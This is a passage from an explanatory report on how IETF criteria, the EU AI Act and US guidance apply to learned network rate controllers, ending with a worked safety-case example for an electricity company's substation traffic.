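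Under the guidance, the IETF community must agree that a controller for general Internet use meets the criteria on ordinary wired and wireless paths. A controller meant only for a controlled environment, such as a data centre, may rely on data from that environment, and some criteria may not apply. Its designers still have to explain what keeps it there, whether it shares links with Internet traffic, and what would happen if a connection crossed the public Internet. An electricity company with its own cables could therefore justify a much narrower set of tests than a video service could.

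A design meant for general use can be published only as "Experimental" until there is evidence from Internet-scale use. Operators should not make an experimental controller the default. They should run it only where they actively measure it and can switch it off if it misbehaves, which a staged rollout allows.

These rules govern the publication of an RFC, not deployment. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that developers don't wait for the IETF. Cubic carried a significant fraction of Internet connections before anyone submitted a draft in 2015, and it became a proposed standard only in 2023. The first version of BBR failed the criterion on packet loss but still came into wide use. A company could deploy Orca without asking the IETF. RFC 9743 is still useful as a list of tests, and a customer could make it binding by writing it into a contract.

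### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a rate controller

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this entry to organisations that a member state has designated as critical. For digital infrastructure, these can include providers of Internet exchange points, cloud services, data centres, content delivery networks and public communications networks. A designated electricity company would come under the electricity entry instead, even if the AI system ran on its data network. A supplier may not know which customers have been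 designated, but a customer can demand a compliant product without revealing its status.

It is less clear whether a rate controller is a "safety component." The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies the term to a component intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also applies the term to a component whose failure or malfunction endangers them.

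One argument against coverage is the controller's purpose. Aurora's designers built it to raise throughput and reduce delay and loss, and the amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation. The draft guidelines list AI systems that optimise a network or predict its load as examples outside the entry. They also require a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. A full buffer delays packets but doesn't damage the cable or the router. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the entry a narrow gateway in its commentary, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

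The argument that the Act covers a learned rate controller starts from the harm its failure could cause. The amendment excludes performance optimisation, but a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this can include systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. If a learned controller delays the messages that tell a substation to disconnect a damaged line, someone could be hurt, even though its designers only wanted better throughput.

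The draft's road traffic examples support this argument. It classifies a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that only analyses traffic flow. One reason it gives for classifying a similar system as high-risk is that a malfunction could block ambulances. A rate controller is closer to the system that adjusts the lights in that it acts directly on the flow. But cars can collide when traffic lights fail, while delayed packets cause physical harm only if someone or something depends on their arrival.

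The draft is also inconsistent about whether a component can be a safety component if the infrastructure is able to function without it. It treats this independence as a reason not to classify the traffic platform as a safety component, but describes it as typical of an additional safety component when discussing a system that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges. An operator therefore can't settle whether its learned controller is a safety component by showing that the network would run without it.

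A controller that carries ordinary web or video traffic is probably not a safety component, because under the Commission's draft an effect on a service's availability does not by itself make a system one. The answer is less certain for a designated operator whose controller carries messages that protect people. Under the draft, operators should consider whether another system could prevent the harm, so a backup matters here. If a switch reserves capacity for urgent messages whatever the controller does, a controller failure is much less likely to endanger anyone.

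Even then, a lawyer could argue that Annex III covers only systems *intended* as safety components, so dangerous consequences alone would not bring a system within it. Under the draft, the provider's stated purpose determines the intended use. The overriding rule would have little effect on Annex III if a provider could avoid it by describing its product as an optimiser, but no court has settled the question.

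A learned monitor could be easier to classify than the policy it watches. If an electricity company used a trained classifier like Rotman and colleagues' to protect urgent control messages, the classifier's stated purpose would be to prevent harm. It could then be high-risk even if the policy was not.

AI can also be high-risk under the Act if it is part of a product, such as radio equipment, that needs outside approval. This could affect a learned allocator like CMARS if a manufacturer built it into a base station. The amendment excludes products that need approval only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

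The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the drafts in May 2026, before Parliament and the member states adopted the new definition. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Until then, an operator whose controller is a borderline case should write down why it thinks the controller is or is not covered, including what happens if the controller fails and no backup takes over.

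### The duties if it does

The amendment moved the start of these duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An operator that trains its own controller is both provider and user.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to identify and reduce risks, and to test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider set beforehand. A provider that chose a delay limit after seeing the test results would not comply. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. For infrastructure systems, the provider checks its own compliance, so no outside body has to repeat the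 tests.

The Act also sets quality requirements for training, validation and test data. These are awkward to apply to reinforcement learning, because a controller like Aurora learns from simulated links instead of a fixed set of examples. The sensible equivalent is a record of which capacities, delays, buffers and competing flows the simulator generated, and how they compare with the operator's own paths.

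Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and stop it. Nobody can approve 25 decisions a second for each connection, so staff have to oversee a rate controller through alarms they understand and a tested way to switch to the fallback. Adding a human supervisor does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

The system must also record events automatically, and the provider and user must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act requires records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, not necessarily every decision. Ten senders that each decide every 40 milliseconds make about four billion decisions in six months, so an operator could record only a sample of ordinary decisions, along with each change of weights, each alarm and each switch to the fallback. The technical documentation must contain enough information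 for an authority to assess whether the system complies, although smaller companies may use a simplified form.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act applies to a system in service before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is debatable whether retraining a controller without changing its architecture counts as a design change, and an operator that retrains monthly would face the question within weeks of the deadline.

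An operator that buys a controller and turns it into a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original supplier must then normally hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not put the system to high-risk use. An operator that ignores such a warning could have to prove that a neural network is safe without any right to the supplier's evidence.

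### Guidance in the United States

The closest American guidance concerns operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The principles, which are not legally binding, advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether each use is justified, establish governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe measures. This guidance doesn't extend to a learned rate controller for a consumer video service, but a controller used to send substation readings would be close to its subject.

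The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. It advises organisations to demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that the remaining risk is within a limit they set themselves.

### From claim to evidence to assumption

An operator can combine these requirements in a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. The argument breaks the claim "the controller is safe" into narrower claims and links each one to its evidence and the assumptions that evidence depends on.

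Suppose an electricity company has ten substations sharing the example link. They send readings that must reach the control room within 100 milliseconds, and they transfer large amounts of data at night. A learned controller sets the sending rates, and a hand-written rule limits each substation to 18 packets in flight.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Related requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings that are not lost arrive in time | At most 180 packets can queue, so waiting takes up to 72 milliseconds and transit another 20 | No other senders use the link, and it keeps its full capacity | Long queues in RFC 9743, robustness in the AI Act |
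| Nightly transfers do not stall | 10,000 emulated runs without a failure | The runs are independent and match the real network | Starvation and fairness in RFC 9743, testing in the AI Act |
| Sending rates recover after a route change | Emulated tests and a drill on the backup route | The route's capacity and delay stay as tested | Route changes in RFC 9743, robustness in the AI Act |
| The substations run the tested weights | Each machine checks a digital fingerprint of the file | Each machine also performs the arithmetic as tested | Documentation and logs in the AI Act |
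| Staff can switch to the fallback quickly | A timed drill | The command gets through when the link is congested | Oversight in the AI Act, fail-safe measures in the US principles |

The company can use the assumptions to identify which claims to reconsider when something changes. If the backup route has the same transit time but carries only 15 Mbps, 180 packets take 144 milliseconds to drain and readings can arrive late. The company would have to lower the limit to nine packets per substation on that route. Otherwise, the first claim would be false even if the learned controller passed every recovery test.

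The last assumption, also easy to miss, is that the command to switch controllers will arrive on time. If it travels over the congested link, the congestion caused by the failing controller may delay it. A drill under light traffic would not reveal this problem, so the company should repeat the drill with a full queue or send the command over a separate path.

### How much evidence is enough

The evidence for the second claim does not rule out failures. After 10,000 successful runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, so at 500 transfers a night the company could still have about one stalled transfer a week.

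None of these documents says whether that is acceptable. RFC 9743 generally sets no thresholds for its criteria and leaves the IETF community to weigh the results. The AI Act requires thresholds but lets the provider choose them, subject to its general requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable. The Commission's draft guidelines help to decide whether the Act's duties apply, but they don't specify how many tests would satisfy those duties. The American guidance sets no numerical limit.

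The documents also don't specify how far one kind of evidence can replace another. A proof that small measurement errors never reverse a decision might justify fewer tests with noisy measurements, but they don't specify how many fewer. European standards may eventually give more detail about testing, but they are late, which was one reason for postponing the duties. Because they are written for many kinds of AI, they are also unlikely to specify a queueing delay for substation readings.

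The company therefore has to base its limits on the consequences of failure. If staff can repeat a stalled backup the next night, one failure a week may be tolerable. If the transfer instead carries settings that protect equipment from an approaching storm, the company might accept no more than one failure in a million runs. Supporting that limit would take about three million successful runs. The company could also send those settings over a separate link with a simple, fixed sending rate and use the learned controller only for backups.
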